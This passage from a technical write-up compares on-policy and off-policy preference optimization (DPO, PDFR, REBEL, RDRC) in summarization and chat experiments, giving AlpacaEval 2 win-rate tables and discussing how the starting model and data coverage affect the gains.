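Kim and colleagues tested on-policy DPO on summarization with a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model. A larger Pythia reward model provided the preference labels, and GPT-5-mini compared the trained models' summaries with the starting model's. Over five rounds and five repeated runs, on-policy DPO kept improving. Off-policy DPO, which made five passes through the first round's data, leveled off early and then got worse. However, on-policy DPO also received five times as many labels, so the experiment does not measure how many labels each method needs to reach a given quality.

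The second experiment trained Llama 3 8B Instruct for general chat, using the learned reward model ArmoRM to judge responses during training. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, where the starting model scored 32.0%. Off-policy DPO and PDFR made three passes through fixed data, and off-policy REBEL made five.

| Method | Off-policy | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
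|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 41.3% | 39.8% | 43.2% | 45.4% | | |
| PDFR | 36.5% | 37.9% | 41.4% | 44.0% | | |
| REBEL | 33.9% | 40.8% | 43.0% | 43.8% | 43.6% | 42.9% |
| RDRC | | 39.0% | 42.2% | 42.7% | 43.9% | 44.1% |

On-policy training ended ahead in all three direct comparisons, and scores on six other benchmarks matched or slightly exceeded the starting model's. REBEL's score fell after the third round, as predicted, but only by 0.9 points, which is well within the variation between random seeds that Xie and colleagues reported for this benchmark.

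These results support using fresh responses more strongly than they support the specific theory. DPO's gains of 7.9, 3.3 and 2.3 points per round are consistent with geometric convergence, but also with any process with diminishing returns. The experiments did not measure coverage or the distance to π*_β, and they did not vary the batch size to look for a threshold.

The starting model also matters. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, compared a model's own responses with responses from the UltraFeedback dataset, which other models wrote. The same preference model labeled both. After one round of DPO, the AlpacaEval 2 scores changed by the following numbers of points:

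| Starting model | Dataset responses | Own responses |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | +3.1 | +9.5 |
| Zephyr 7B, after supervised fine-tuning | +12.7 | +5.6 |
| Phi-2 | +0.2 | −1.6 |

After a first round of training on the dataset, Zephyr gained 12.5 points from a second round on its own responses, but only 3.0 from a second round on the dataset. Sun and colleagues explain this with two stages of training, the first of which benefits from diverse responses and the second from high-quality ones. Coverage offers a compatible explanation. The offline lower bound applies to data from π_ref, and data from other models can cover good responses better than data from a weak starting model. Such data could provide the coverage needed from the first batch, after which the model's own responses become more useful.
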